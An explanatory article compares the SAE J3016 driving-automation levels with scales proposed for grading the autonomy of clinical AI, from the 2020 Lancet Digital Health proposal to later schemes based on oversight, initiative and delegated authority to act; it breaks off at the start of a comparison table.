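# Levels of autonomy for clinical AI modelled on the driving automation scale

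## The driving levels and the clinical work they were applied to

Levels of autonomy for clinical AI are scales that sort medical software by how much of a clinician's work it takes over. A program that warns a doctor about a drug interaction belongs near the bottom, and one that could examine, diagnose and treat any patient without a clinician would belong at the top. Several groups have proposed such scales since 2020, beginning with one in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The scales follow SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines six levels of driving automation, numbered 0 to 5. Each scale is an autonomy ladder, a ranked set of levels in which every step moves some clinical work, or authority over it, from the clinician to the AI.

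People often misread a higher driving level as simply meaning a cleverer car, and this mistake becomes more serious when the levels are applied to medicine.

### How J3016 divides up driving

SAE International, an association of car, aerospace and commercial-vehicle engineers, first issued J3016, the standard that defines the driving automation levels, in January 2014. Its task force adopted most of an earlier scale from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a level for full automation at the top. The definitions below come from the April 2021 revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The International Organization for Standardization publishes a technically equivalent text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). That text is now marked "to be revised",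 so details may change.

The levels divide up the dynamic driving task, which is everything someone must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It has six parts: steering, controlling speed, monitoring the surroundings, responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres such as a lane change, and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals. It excludes decisions about whether, when and where to travel. SAE calls the monitoring and responding parts together "object and event detection and response". An example is noticing a shape at the kerb, recognising it as a child, getting ready to brake and then braking.

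Fallback is the response when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it was designed for. A human performing the fallback can either take over the driving or stop somewhere safe. A system performing its own fallback brings the car to a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop such as parking on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights flashing. SAE treats fallback as a separate job from driving because competence at one does not guarantee competence at the other. For example, a system may handle dense motorway traffic but have no safe response when its radar fails.

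The conditions make up the operating domain, which SAE calls the operational design domain. They can include road types, speeds, weather, daylight and geography. One of SAE's examples is a truck that carries parts from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, on specified roads and only by day.

With these terms in place, the six levels come down to who does what:

| Level | Name | Steering and speed | Detecting and responding to events | Fallback | Operating domain |
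| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | Human who stands ready | Limited |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
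| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap to the car ahead, is a Level 1 feature. A feature that does this while also steering within the lane is Level 2.

Levels 2 and 3 differ in who watches the road. A Level 2 car may steer and brake by itself for a whole journey, but the driver has to supervise throughout because the system cannot recognise some events. At Level 3 the system watches the road and the human may stop supervising. The human still has to be receptive, which SAE distinguishes from monitoring with the example of a fire alarm, which people can hear and react to without watching it. When a Level 3 system reaches its limits, it issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the human takes over. The human must also react to obvious faults that trigger no request, such as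 a burst tyre.

The fallback is the human's responsibility at Level 3 and the system's at Level 4. The user of a Level 4 motorway feature can be asleep when the motorway ends, and if they don't respond to an alert, the system brings the car to a safe stop. A feature that can pull over by itself in most situations is still Level 3 if it depends on a human in the others. A Level 3 system also disengages immediately when the user asks, whereas a Level 4 system may delay, for instance until the car is out of a tight bend.

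A Level 5 system could drive on any road and in any conditions that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage, which excludes white-out snowstorms and flooded roads. A Level 4 system can be just as automated, but only within a limited domain, such as a campus or a city centre.

Level 3 has drawn the most criticism. Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*, describes the levels by the human's role: at Levels 1 and 2 the system assists the driver, at Level 3 the driver assists the system as a backup, and at Levels 4 and 5 the human is a passenger. The known problems he lists include the lack of requirements for a safe transition between levels and the question of what should happen when a Level 3 driver ignores the request to intervene. The 2021 revision of J3016 describes a remedy, an automatic stop in the lane, but SAE treats it as an optional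 vehicle function outside the taxonomy. Fernández Llorca regards Level 3 as a perhaps necessary but undesirable stage on the way to higher levels. A clinician whom software calls into a case halfway through would be in much the same position as the Level 3 driver, and would have to catch up on the patient's history.

### A description, with an order but no merit

SAE describes its level assignments as "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that a higher number implies nothing about merit, technical sophistication or the order in which features should reach the market. Airport shuttles, for example, have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed tracks behind physical barriers. A Level 3 feature that works in mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to engineer. An accurate description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 therefore needs both its level and its operating domain.

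The levels in the table are clearly ordered, so "nominal" overstates the point a little. At each step the system keeps what it had and takes on more, and SAE lists a "step-wise progression through the levels" among its improvements on the German scale. It is sensible to read the levels as ordered only by how much of the driving is left to the human. The standard does not present a high level as a goal or a sign of quality.

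According to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, so the manufacturer assigns it based on what the feature is designed to do. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it on public roads. The user of a Level 3 car who has fallen asleep still officially counts as ready to take over. By the same logic, a doctor who approves every software suggestion without reading it would still count as the supervisor. The level describes only who is supposed to do what, so evidence of what people and systems actually do has to come from other sources.

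Levels also apply to individual features. One car can have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking, and its level at any moment depends on which one is running. Fernández Llorca calls it a common misconception that a level applies to the whole vehicle. The same mistake is easy to make with hospital software that has several functions.

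SAE's rule on warnings is the hardest to apply to medicine. SAE puts blind-spot alerts and lane-departure warnings outside its taxonomy because they do none of the driving on a sustained basis and leave the driver's role unchanged. A car with only such aids is at Level 0. Even automatic emergency braking does not raise it to Level 1, because the intervention is momentary and the driver keeps driving. Much clinical software informs or warns, and a scale that copied the rule strictly would put all of it at the lowest level. But interpreting scans is a large part of a radiologist's job, and software that reads a scan does some of that job, whereas a lane-departure warning does none of the driving. J3016 offers little guidance on where to place such software, so anyone adapting it to medicine has to decide.

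SAE avoids the word "autonomous" for driving systems, but medical authors kept it. SAE avoids it partly because some people use it for anything from Level 3 upwards and others for Level 5 alone, and partly because even the most advanced systems follow their users' commands and do not govern themselves.

### Four functions in one consultation

An ordinary visit to a general practitioner contains all the parts of clinical work. Suppose a woman comes in with two days of burning pain when she urinates.

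Several people normally share the work of data gathering. The patient supplies the history, the doctor chooses the questions, and a nurse or laboratory supplies the measurements. For example, a doctor asks a patient about fever, back pain, earlier infections, allergies and whether she could be pregnant, and a nurse takes her temperature and dips a test strip into a urine sample.

The next step is interpretation. The strip suggests infection, and the patient has no fever or back pain, so the doctor concludes that she probably has a simple bladder infection that has not reached her kidneys. In general practice the doctor does this alone, but in a hospital part of it is often done by a specialist, such as a radiologist or pathologist, who may never meet the patient.

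The doctor then proposes a short course of an antibiotic and tells the patient to come back if she develops a fever. This recommendation normally comes from the doctor, though the patient has a say and might prefer to wait a day.

Finally, someone with the legal power to prescribe, usually a doctor, signs the prescription. Sign-off means that a person with authority makes a clinical decision final so that it can be carried out. Here, the pharmacist may dispense the drug only after the prescription is signed.

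In a ten-minute appointment, the doctor may go from interpretation to signature in under a minute without noticing that they are separate functions. The separation becomes clear when different people or software do the work. A questionnaire on a tablet can gather the history and do nothing else. A program can read the test strip without suggesting a treatment, or suggest a treatment from findings that a human typed in. The doctor may also repeat some functions, since an odd result can call for another question or test.

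Data gathering and interpretation correspond roughly to detecting objects and events on the road, and recommendation to planning a manoeuvre. Sign-off has no counterpart in J3016. When a car's software turns the wheel, the decision and its execution are practically one event. In medicine they are separate steps, so a system can do all the reasoning in a case and still have no power to act on it. Two equally capable clinical systems can therefore differ completely in authority, and the driving levels do not record that difference.

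Driving and clinical work also differ in how much time a person has to take over. A driver taking over from a Level 3 system has seconds, while the doctor in the example could review a doubtful case later in the day and a doctor in an emergency department might have a few minutes. SAE excludes the choice of destination from the driving task, but the equivalent choice in medicine is part of the consultation, because what the patient wants from treatment affects what the doctor should recommend.

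### Why medicine borrowed the driving levels

Before there were scales of autonomy levels, writers on medical AI mostly distinguished assistive AI, which informs a clinician who makes the decision, from autonomous AI, which decides without one. *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, defines autonomous systems as those that make clinical decisions without human oversight and whose creator assumes medical liability. Its example is a system that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, at the point of care. The definition is useful because a company that calls its product autonomous thereby accepts liability for the product's decisions.

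With only two categories, assistive and autonomous, each covers very different programs. In the bladder-infection case, the assistive category includes both a program that displays the test-strip result in colour and one that takes the history, makes the diagnosis and drafts the prescription for the doctor to sign with one click. The first program barely changes the doctor's work, while the second leaves the doctor only to sign, perhaps with little thought. The autonomous category is just as wide. It would include both a program that treats uncomplicated bladder infections in adult women and sends everyone else to a doctor, and a hypothetical program that treats any patient for any condition.

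Knowing who decides does not settle who monitors the system while it works, who takes over when it fails, or which patients it is for. J3016 makes almost the same three distinctions at the boundaries between levels 2 and 3, 3 and 4, and 4 and 5, respectively, which explains much of its appeal. *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, a project page from Harvard's Artificial Intelligence in Medicine programme, gives as its motive that nobody had yet defined the range of intended autonomy "in a nuanced fashion", although it is critical to assessing a system's risk. Surgery already had a precedent in *Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017), which cited the driving levels and proposed six levels for medical robots, from a tele-operated device that follows the surgeon's commands to a robotic surgeon that needs no human.

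Eric Topol, a cardiologist at Scripps Research in California, applied the comparison to medical AI as a whole. His 2019 review in *Nature Medicine*, *High-performance medicine*, has a figure that compares the levels of self-driving cars with medicine. Topol used it to argue that medicine was very unlikely ever to pass Level 3, conditional automation, in which humans oversee how algorithms interpret images and data. He thought the aim should be to combine the strengths of machines and clinicians, not to reach Level 4 or 5.

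Topol's levels differ slightly from SAE's. His Level 3 kept continuous human oversight of the system's output, which belongs to Level 2 in J3016. At J3016's Level 3, the human no longer supervises but must be ready to take over when alerted. Topol also described Level 4 as having human backup in very limited conditions, whereas J3016 limits the conditions in which a Level 4 system operates and requires no human backup within them. "No further than Level 3" was therefore a stricter limit on Topol's scale than it would be on SAE's, and the level numbers had already changed meaning before anyone built a full clinical scale on them.

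The software has changed a great deal since 2019. In June 2026, *Nature* published papers on two medical agents, AI systems that carry out a series of clinical steps on their own. MIRA, from a team in Dresden, works inside an isolated copy of an electronic health record system. The team evaluated it on more than 500 real emergency-department cases, Nature Asia reported. MIRA questioned a second AI, which played the patient and gave answers that matched the documented history, and could choose from over 85,000 options for ordering tests and taking other steps. Its diagnoses were more accurate than those of the physicians it was compared with, according to TU Dresden (2026). The other agent, AMIE, manages patients across several consultations. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* reports that both systems matched or outperformed physicians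 in simulation. It adds that the researchers do not consider them ready for autonomous use, because the work with simulated patients has yet to be repeated in real hospitals.

MIRA gathered data, interpreted it, recommended treatment and entered prescriptions, though only in a simulated hospital. Results like these make it hard to defend a ceiling at Level 3 on the grounds that software cannot do more. The case for a ceiling now depends on whether the performance holds up with real patients and, even if it does, whether a clinician should keep the final say. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, supports keeping clinicians in that role, arguing that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors.

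## The 2020 Lancet Digital Health proposal

In 2020, a year after Topol's figure, three members of the Harvard programme, Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak, turned the comparison with driving into a scale. *Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence*, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, is a Comment, a short opinion article with no new data. Much of it gives advice on testing and liability.

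Bitterman and colleagues expected clinicians to work with many task-specific programs, some far more automated than others, rather than be replaced outright by AI. They argued that autonomy was widely seen as crucial to risk but poorly defined, citing sources including a 2019 report from the American Medical Association's board and a February 2020 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) workshop on AI in radiological imaging.

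Bitterman and colleagues found the split between assistive and autonomous AI useful for settling who is liable for an error and what insurers should pay for. In 2020 IDx-DR, an autonomous program that diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, received its own American billing code, according to the National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment* (2022). Because each category covered a range of autonomy, Bitterman and colleagues kept the two as "umbrellas" and graded the systems under them.

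In the proposal, autonomy is part of a product's intended use, meaning what its developer intends the algorithm to do. SAE similarly treats a level as a description of a system's design. On this reading, a hospital that lets a decision-support program run unattended is misusing it, and the program's level stays the same.

### Three determinants of risk

The scale rests on three "central determinants of autonomy-related risk", and each has a counterpart in J3016.

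One element of the proposal is "the responsible agent for medical event monitoring and response", which corresponds to SAE's object and event detection and response. For example, if a patient's blood pressure drops suddenly on a hospital ward, either a nurse or a program is responsible for noticing and responding.

The proposal also includes an "expected and available backup decision-maker", the medical version of fallback. A backup can be expected but barely available. For example, a rural clinic may expect an eye specialist to handle any case its software can't, but the nearest specialist may have a three-month waiting list. Availability depends on staffing in medicine, while in the driving standard it can mostly be assumed, because the person who takes over from a Level 3 car is usually sitting in it.

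The last determinant is how specific the system's operating domain is. This domain consists of the medical domain, health-care system and population. For example, a program might be limited to detecting diabetic eye disease in adults in primary care. The health-care system matters because cameras, record systems and staff differ between a teaching hospital and a village practice.

J3016 also classifies systems by who steers and controls the speed, but Bitterman and colleagues' scale has no equivalent criterion. Steering and speed control are the main difference between J3016's Levels 0, 1 and 2, so a medical scale with more than one level at the bottom needed another way to tell them apart. Judging by the names of the levels, Bitterman and colleagues used the kind of output that the software gives the clinician.

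### The five levels

*When Doctors and AI Interact* (Verdicchio and Perin, 2022) lists the names of the five levels in order. The table shows them next to the driving levels with the same numbers.

| Number | J3016 | Bitterman and colleagues | Umbrella |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No driving automation | No such level | None |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Data presentation | Assistive |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Clinical decision-support | Assistive |
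| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Conditional automation | Autonomous |
| 4 | High driving automation | High automation | Autonomous |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Full automation | Autonomous |

**Level 1, data presentation.** The software shows information to a clinician, who does the rest. HeartFlow FFRCT seems to belong here, based on the National Academy of Medicine's description. It uses CT scans to build a three-dimensional picture of the heart and its major vessels, to help doctors look for blocked arteries. Bitterman and colleagues wanted even Level 1 systems to go through a closely supervised pilot in a real clinic.

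At **level 2, clinical decision-support**, the software comes closer to giving an answer than at level 1, but the clinician still makes the judgement. A likely example is Cognoa's autism tool for children aged 18 months to five years. It combines a parent's questionnaire, videos of the child and a clinician's questionnaire to give a yes-or-no prediction of autism. The FDA authorized it as a diagnostic aid, so the clinician still makes the diagnosis.

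The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is not sharp. A program that outlines a suspicious patch on a mammogram is presenting data, but it also directs the radiologist's attention, which many radiologists would call decision support. The three determinants don't help much in separating the two levels, because the clinician is responsible for responding at both.

**Level 3, conditional automation.** Bitterman and colleagues call the clinician at this level the "backup operator". In the bladder-infection example, a Level 3 program might handle the ordinary cases and bring in a doctor when a patient reports fever or back pain. The doctor would not check each case as it went through.

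**Level 4, high automation.** The text of the Comment does not discuss this level separately. If it keeps its J3016 meaning of a system with its own fallback in a limited domain, IDx-DR is a natural candidate. IDx-DR diagnoses diabetic retinopathy, including swelling at the centre of the retina, without a specialist physician. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023), written by employees of the company that makes IDx-DR, reports that the FDA authorized it in 2018 as the first fully autonomous AI system. Autonomous software for a single disease was therefore on the market two years before the scale appeared.

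**Level 5, full automation.** The system can work fully autonomously in any medical setting.

The line between assistive and autonomous AI falls between Levels 2 and 3. The clinician makes the decision below that line and the system makes it above, although a clinician may still take over at Level 3. When discussing liability, Bitterman and colleagues treat Level 3 as a special case among autonomous systems, which also places it above the line. In one passage they loosely write of "level 1 autonomous AI systems", although Level 1 is assistive on their scale.

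The National Academy of Medicine cites the same Comment but draws the line between assistive and autonomous tools differently. It says that assistive tools "involve a human to some degree in the analysis and decision-making process". A Level 3 system could meet that description, because a clinician takes over some of its cases. A hospital that bought only "assistive" software under the Academy's wording might therefore end up with conditional automation, which Bitterman and colleagues count as autonomous.

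### Five levels where the standard has six

Bitterman and colleagues write that the driving scale has five levels, "ranging from no automation to full automation". They attribute it to the US Department of Transportation and cite the 2018 edition of J3016. That standard has six levels over that range, and five only if "no automation" is left out. *Levels of Autonomous Radiology* (2022) correctly reports six.

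The lack of a Level 0 would be harmless by itself, because a hospital without AI has no AI system to classify. But the medical scale's Levels 1 and 2 don't correspond to those in J3016, where the system controls part of the car's motion. Data presentation and decision support control nothing, so under SAE's rule on warnings both would be at Level 0. The mismatch is easy to miss because the top three levels have the same numbers and names in both scales.

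The medical scale therefore has two levels for software that would fall under one level in J3016, and no obvious place for software that acts while a human supervises. Suppose a pump adjusts the flow of a drug by itself while a nurse watches the patient and can stop the pump. In driving terms this is Level 1 or 2. On the medical scale it goes beyond decision support, because the pump changes the dose without waiting for a decision. But it doesn't fit conditional automation either, because the nurse monitors the patient throughout and is more than a backup.

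The choice still has a good practical justification. Much of the medical AI on sale in 2020 only informed clinicians, particularly in radiology, which had more FDA-authorized AI tools than any other specialty. A strict copy of J3016 would have put nearly all of those tools at Level 0, making the scale of little use to a regulator comparing them. The drawback is that "Level 2" means quite different things in a car and in a clinic.

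### Why they thought Level 5 was unlikely soon

Bitterman and colleagues predicted that Level 5 was "unlikely to be safely achieved in the near term" because of the testing it would require. Developers can test a model on stored data from the kind of patients it is meant for, but these tests often take place under ideal conditions. In a clinic, the model has to work with other software, particular machines and users who vary a great deal. Developers therefore also have to evaluate it in practice, and repeat that evaluation for every new medical domain and population.

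A Level 5 system is supposed to work in "any medical setting". A Level 4 system for one disease in one patient population might need only one evaluation. A hypothetical system that covered 200 conditions in five populations would need up to 1,000, and it would still cover far less than Level 5 requires.

The argument doesn't depend on how capable the software is, so the progress since 2020 has not refuted it. MIRA and AMIE can do far more than the programs Bitterman and colleagues had in mind, but the evidence for them still comes from simulation. The word "safely" in the forecast also matters, because under J3016's approach a developer could design a system for every setting and call it Level 5 before anyone had shown that it worked. Bitterman and colleagues predicted that gathering the evidence would take much longer than designing the system.

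The proposal's weak point is its assumption that every domain needs its own evaluation. This was clearly right for the narrow programs of 2020, because one program's success at reading retinas is no evidence that a different program can read mammograms. It is less obvious for a single general system. Medical schools test students on a sample of diseases and populations and infer the rest, and a regulator could in principle do the same with software. The best objection to sampling is that a model can do well on the sample and still fail in a group of patients that the sample missed, and nobody would know until it had harmed some of them. The strength of this objection depends on how evenly general systems perform across patient groups, which researchers can measure.

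Verdicchio and Perin oppose full automation in medicine. They argue that humans should keep ultimate control over what the system does because only humans can bear moral responsibility. This objection would still apply even if better test results weakened the forecast about Level 5.

### What the short Comment leaves undefined

The proposal does not define its central term, "medical event". The term suits a ward, where patients can get worse at any hour and someone has to monitor them, but it is less suited to software that reads a single retinal photograph. The only "event" there is whatever the image shows, so monitoring is the same as diagnosis.

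The determinant also combines monitoring and response, as if the same agent always did both. In much of medicine, different agents do them. For sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, prediction tools such as HCA Healthcare's SPOT search patients' records for signs of the condition, and a doctor or nurse responds. The National Academy of Medicine reports that tools of this kind can detect those signs as much as 12 to 48 hours sooner than traditional methods. Whoever classifies such a tool has to decide whether to go by the monitoring, which makes it look autonomous, or by the response, which makes it decision support.

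The proposal also has no rule for a system whose determinants suggest different levels. For example, a program might work without any backup, which suggests a high level, but only on a single rare disease. Another might cover all of general practice, which also suggests a high level, but always have a doctor on call. J3016 avoids this problem because it uses the operating domain only to separate Level 5 from the levels below it.

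This uncertainty may explain a disagreement over IDx-DR's level of automation. Wellnhofer (2022), in *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, uses the same three determinants but describes IDx-DR as "full automation". That description fits if "full" means that no clinician takes part in the diagnosis, but not if it means working in any medical setting, since IDx-DR diagnoses only diabetic eye disease.

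The levels also leave out severity of harm, although Bitterman and colleagues call their model risk-based. A program that chooses an acne cream and one that chooses a chemotherapy dose could have the same monitoring, backup and specificity, and so the same level. Medical device regulators, as Wellnhofer explains, generally regulate more strictly where the potential harm is greater. Bitterman and colleagues claim to grade only the risk that comes from autonomy, but a regulator who used the level alone would treat the two programs the same way.

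Verdicchio and Perin object to something more basic, which is that the scheme recognises only two parties, "clinician" and "AI". They give the example of a program that measures the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, and flags malformations. At least six parties affect its result:

- the maker of the MRI scanner
- the supplier of the software that cleans up the images
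- the people behind the reference atlas of an average brain
- the researchers who chose which measurements to use
- the programmers
- the clinician

Any of them could cause a missed diagnosis. For instance, the atlas could hide a malformation when the software rescales the image of the patient's brain to match the atlas. A deep-learning system, which learns from labelled examples, adds two more parties, the people who choose the network's settings and the people who supply the training data.

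This is a strong objection to using the levels to assign blame, but a weaker one to using them to describe who does what during care. A nurse on a night shift needs to know whether she or the software is supposed to be monitoring the patient, regardless of the brain atlas's history.

The Comment did not become a standard as J3016 did. In February 2026, *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data*, a study with health professionals who work on reducing cardiac risk, noted that medicine still had no standardized levels of AI autonomy.

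## Later ladders and what each one sorts by

Bitterman and colleagues' scale had no obvious place for a pump that changes a drug's dose while a nurse watches. A scale from the following year has one, probably because the group that wrote it was working on software that chooses doses. Later groups built their levels around language models that give unprompted warnings or agents that prepare orders. The resulting ladders share level numbers, and sometimes level names, but rank systems by different things.

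### Who acts and who keeps watch

Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) defined five levels, numbered 0 to 4, in *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*. They wanted to know how safety requirements should change from level to level, and cited Topol's review and the 2020 Comment as earlier scales. Some of them had developed the AI Clinician, a program that recommends how much intravenous fluid and blood-pressure medication to give patients with sepsis.

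For a program that doses drugs, the levels are:

- **Level 0:** there is no AI, and patients get standard care.
- **Level 1:** the AI suggests a dose, which the clinician is free to ignore.
- **Level 2:** the AI changes the dose while clinicians continually check it.
- **Level 3:** the AI changes the dose without continuous checks and alerts a clinician when it is very uncertain.
- **Level 4:** the AI changes the dose and no human backup is available.

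Each step changes the clinician's job, from deciding to checking, then to being on call, and finally to having no part in the dosing. The pump with a watching nurse is at Level 2. Festor and colleagues distinguish the levels by how the human and AI interact to reach a decision and who is responsible for it. They include Level 0 as a baseline for measuring the performance and safety of the other levels.

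Greater skill does not move a system up this ladder, but a Level 3 program must be able to detect when its output might be wrong, because nobody else is watching for mistakes. A program without this ability would be unsuitable for Level 3 even if it were excellent at choosing doses.

Festor and colleagues also assigned some real systems to levels. Software that detects strokes on brain scans and alerts physicians is at Level 1. Prototypes that control sedation during surgery are at Level 2 because an anaesthetist supervises throughout and can take over at any point. Their example of Level 3 is a ventilator that adapts to the patient in order to speed up weaning, the gradual return to breathing without a machine.

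The sedation example shows a difference in autonomy that the level numbers don't capture. The anaesthetist sets how much of the drug should be in a part of the patient's body, and the system adjusts the flow to reach that target. Festor and colleagues write that autonomy arises only when a system is not working directly to a precise human specification. The AI Clinician has no such specification. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a strategy that maximises future reward, and doctors have no agreed gold standard for treating sepsis that could serve as a target. If one pump followed a doctor's target and another chose its own, with the same nurse watching both, both would be at Level 2, even though the second is more autonomous by Festor and colleagues' account.

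The scale's highest level, Level 4, describes a system that handles every situation "within its defined scope of use". This is equivalent to J3016's Level 4 rather than its Level 5, so the scale has no level for a system that works everywhere. In 2021 Festor and colleagues considered even Level 4 unrealistic for drug dosing, and questioned whether it would ever be desirable in health care.

### Initiative as well as control

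A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, usually waits for a question, whereas a dosing program acts whenever the patient's condition changes. In *BehaviorSFT*, Kim, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked when a clinical agent built on such a model should do more than answer. They call an agent reactive if it gives only the information requested, and proactive if it volunteers information, raises concerns or suggests actions without being asked. They adapted J3016 into six levels to describe how this behavior should change as agents become more autonomous.

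At Level 0 (no automation) and Level 1 (clinician assistance), the AI provides information on request or simple alerts. At Level 2 (partial automation, or "reactive support"), it carries out specific tasks that a clinician commands. At Level 3 (conditional automation, or "contextual proactivity"), it performs proactive tasks and makes some decisions within a limited clinical context. Level 4 is high automation with proactive decision support, and Level 5 is full automation.

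Kim and colleagues' level names closely follow J3016, but their Level 3 means something different. In a car, a Level 3 system does all the driving and the human can stop watching the road. Their examples of Level 3 behaviour include suggesting possible diagnoses and recommending next steps as a case develops. Festor and colleagues would put a program that did only this at Level 1, because the clinician still makes every decision.

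A program can have a lot of initiative and little authority, or the reverse. In the bladder-infection example, a program with more initiative might notice unprompted that the patient is allergic to the antibiotic the doctor has chosen, yet have no power to change the prescription. A program with more authority might do nothing until the doctor presses a button, then choose a drug and send the prescription straight to the pharmacy.

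Kim and colleagues also built a test, BehaviorBench, with 142,496 tasks based on published case reports. Three commercial models available at the time, answering by majority vote, averaged 98.2 out of 100 on the reactive tasks and 94.3 on the proactive ones. Their weakest result was 82.5, for predicting the next clinical action. A small open model the team trained to choose between reactive and proactive modes scored 91.7 on those predictions, compared with 84.8 for the same model after ordinary training. This suggests that developers can improve the skills behind initiative without giving a model any new permission to act. However, the tasks are multiple-choice questions, and a model that can find an omission when asked to look for one won't necessarily mention it unprompted during a ward round.

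Initiative doesn't sort the levels consistently either. Kim and colleagues describe alerting as a key form of proactive behaviour, but they put simple alerts in the lowest band. A drug-interaction warning is unsolicited but seems to belong there because it is simple, so the sophistication of the software also affects its level.

Their placement of existing systems also reflects what the systems can do in research, whether or not any hospital has authorised them to do it. They put MediQ, which asks for missing information, and an early version of AMIE at or near Level 3. They describe AI Co-Scientist, a research system that treats no patients, as conceptually similar to Level 4 because it works for long periods with little supervision.

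### A scale borrowed from general AI

*Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model* (Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues, 2026) includes another scale from 0 to 5 in its supplement. The scale is part of a table reviewing existing schemes and is not a new medical ladder. The table cites its source as a 2023 paper by Morris and colleagues on levels of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Level 0 has no AI, and the roles at Levels 1 to 5 are tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and agent, which match those in that paper.

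Morris and colleagues designed these levels for AI in general and linked them to capability. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, their view is that higher levels of autonomy become achievable as AI grows more capable. Users can still choose a lower level than the technology allows, for example because of the risks.

Safavi-Naini and colleagues' medical paper changed the wording of Level 2, so that it is about who approves the work rather than who starts it. In the original, an AI consultant at this level plays a substantive role "but only when invoked by a human". In the paper's table, it has a considerable role and a human confirms what it does. A program that automatically reads every new chest scan and holds its report until a radiologist confirms it would fit the medical version but not the original, because nobody invoked it.

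Safavi-Naini and colleagues don't use the 0-to-5 scale for their own framework. Their variable is "assigned authority", which has three modes:

- In monitoring, the AI observes clinical reasoning and gives feedback without directly influencing the current decision.
- In augmentation, the AI contributes to the reasoning but humans keep the leading role.
- In automation, the AI replaces human thinking at one stage of the reasoning, and humans check the results afterwards.

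A developer has to declare a mode for each competence claimed for the system, so one system can have several modes. Safavi-Naini and colleagues give the example of a heart-monitoring patch worn by a patient who has had episodes of irregular rhythm. The system collects and processes the signal in automation mode, but it classifies the urgency of an abnormal rhythm in augmentation mode because a clinician has to weigh that judgement. Either label would be misleading if applied to the whole system.

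The problem grows when several agents work in a chain. A clinician might use an agent in augmentation mode without knowing that another agent further along runs in automation mode. The chain then has more authority than the clinician thinks. Safavi-Naini and colleagues suggest that, without explicit governance, a chain should present its output with no more authority than its most restricted part.

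Authority is also only one of the framework's eight dimensions. Others include the medical condition, the care setting and the type of clinician. Their options give about 67 billion combinations, many of them clinically irrelevant. Safavi-Naini and colleagues propose using these combinations to specify what a system is competent to do, which a single level number can't show.

### Permission to carry out an action

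For an agent that can prepare and send orders, a more practical question is whether someone has to approve the order first. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* on 24 November 2026, bases a five-level "clinical autonomy gradient" on this question, with levels from A0 to A4.

In the bladder-infection case, a program at A0, informational support, might show the doctor which antibiotics work against local bacteria. At A1, advisory decision support, it would recommend one. At A2, human-confirmed execution, it prepares a prescription ready to send, but a doctor has to authorise it for that patient. At A3, bounded delegated action, it sends prescriptions within set limits without a doctor approving each one. At A4, adaptive autonomous management, the top level, it would presumably follow the patient over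 several days and change the treatment as needed.

Liu and Liu name two of the boundaries. Software crosses the "action-enablement boundary", between A1 and A2, when it starts to prepare actions that a computer can execute. It crosses the "delegation boundary", between A2 and A3, when actions can go ahead without someone authorising that case at the time. Liu and Liu also record how strongly the software influences decisions, how far ahead in time it acts and how much its scope can adapt, but authority to execute and the need for case-by-case authorisation determine the level. An A1 program therefore stays at A1 even if doctors almost always follow its advice.

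Liu and Liu assign a level to a task and an action within a particular hospital's workflow, whereas J3016 and the 2020 proposal both go by what the developer intended. Suppose one hospital has doctors release every prescription the program prepares, while another lets the same program send them. Liu and Liu would place the program at A2 in the first hospital and A3 in the second, but the 2020 proposal would give it the same level in both. A regulator approving a product needs to know its intended use, while a hospital's safety team needs to know what the software is allowed to do on its own wards.

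An older scale distinguishes more finely between kinds of approval. *Exploring trends and autonomy levels of adaptive business intelligence in healthcare*, a systematic review, uses ten levels that the engineer Thomas Sheridan devised for automation in general. At Level 5 the machine acts if the user approves, at Level 6 it acts unless the user vetoes the action within a limited time, and at Level 10 it acts without informing the user. Liu and Liu require explicit authorisation at A2, so a system that treats a doctor's silence as consent would have to be at A3. Their delegation boundary therefore falls between Sheridan's Levels 5 and 6.

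Liu and Liu's article is a viewpoint, and they ask for independent research into whether different people would assign the same levels to the same systems. But execution authority is becoming more common as a criterion. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also classifies systems mainly by how much authority to act a clinician has delegated to them.

### The level names side by side

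The table compares the five- and six-level scales for medicine in general. The fifth column gives the general-purpose scale that Safavi-Naini and colleagues reproduce.

| Level | Bitterman and colleagues | Festor and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Morris's scale in Safavi-Naini and colleagues | Liu and Liu |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No such level | No AI | No automation | No AI | A0: informational support |
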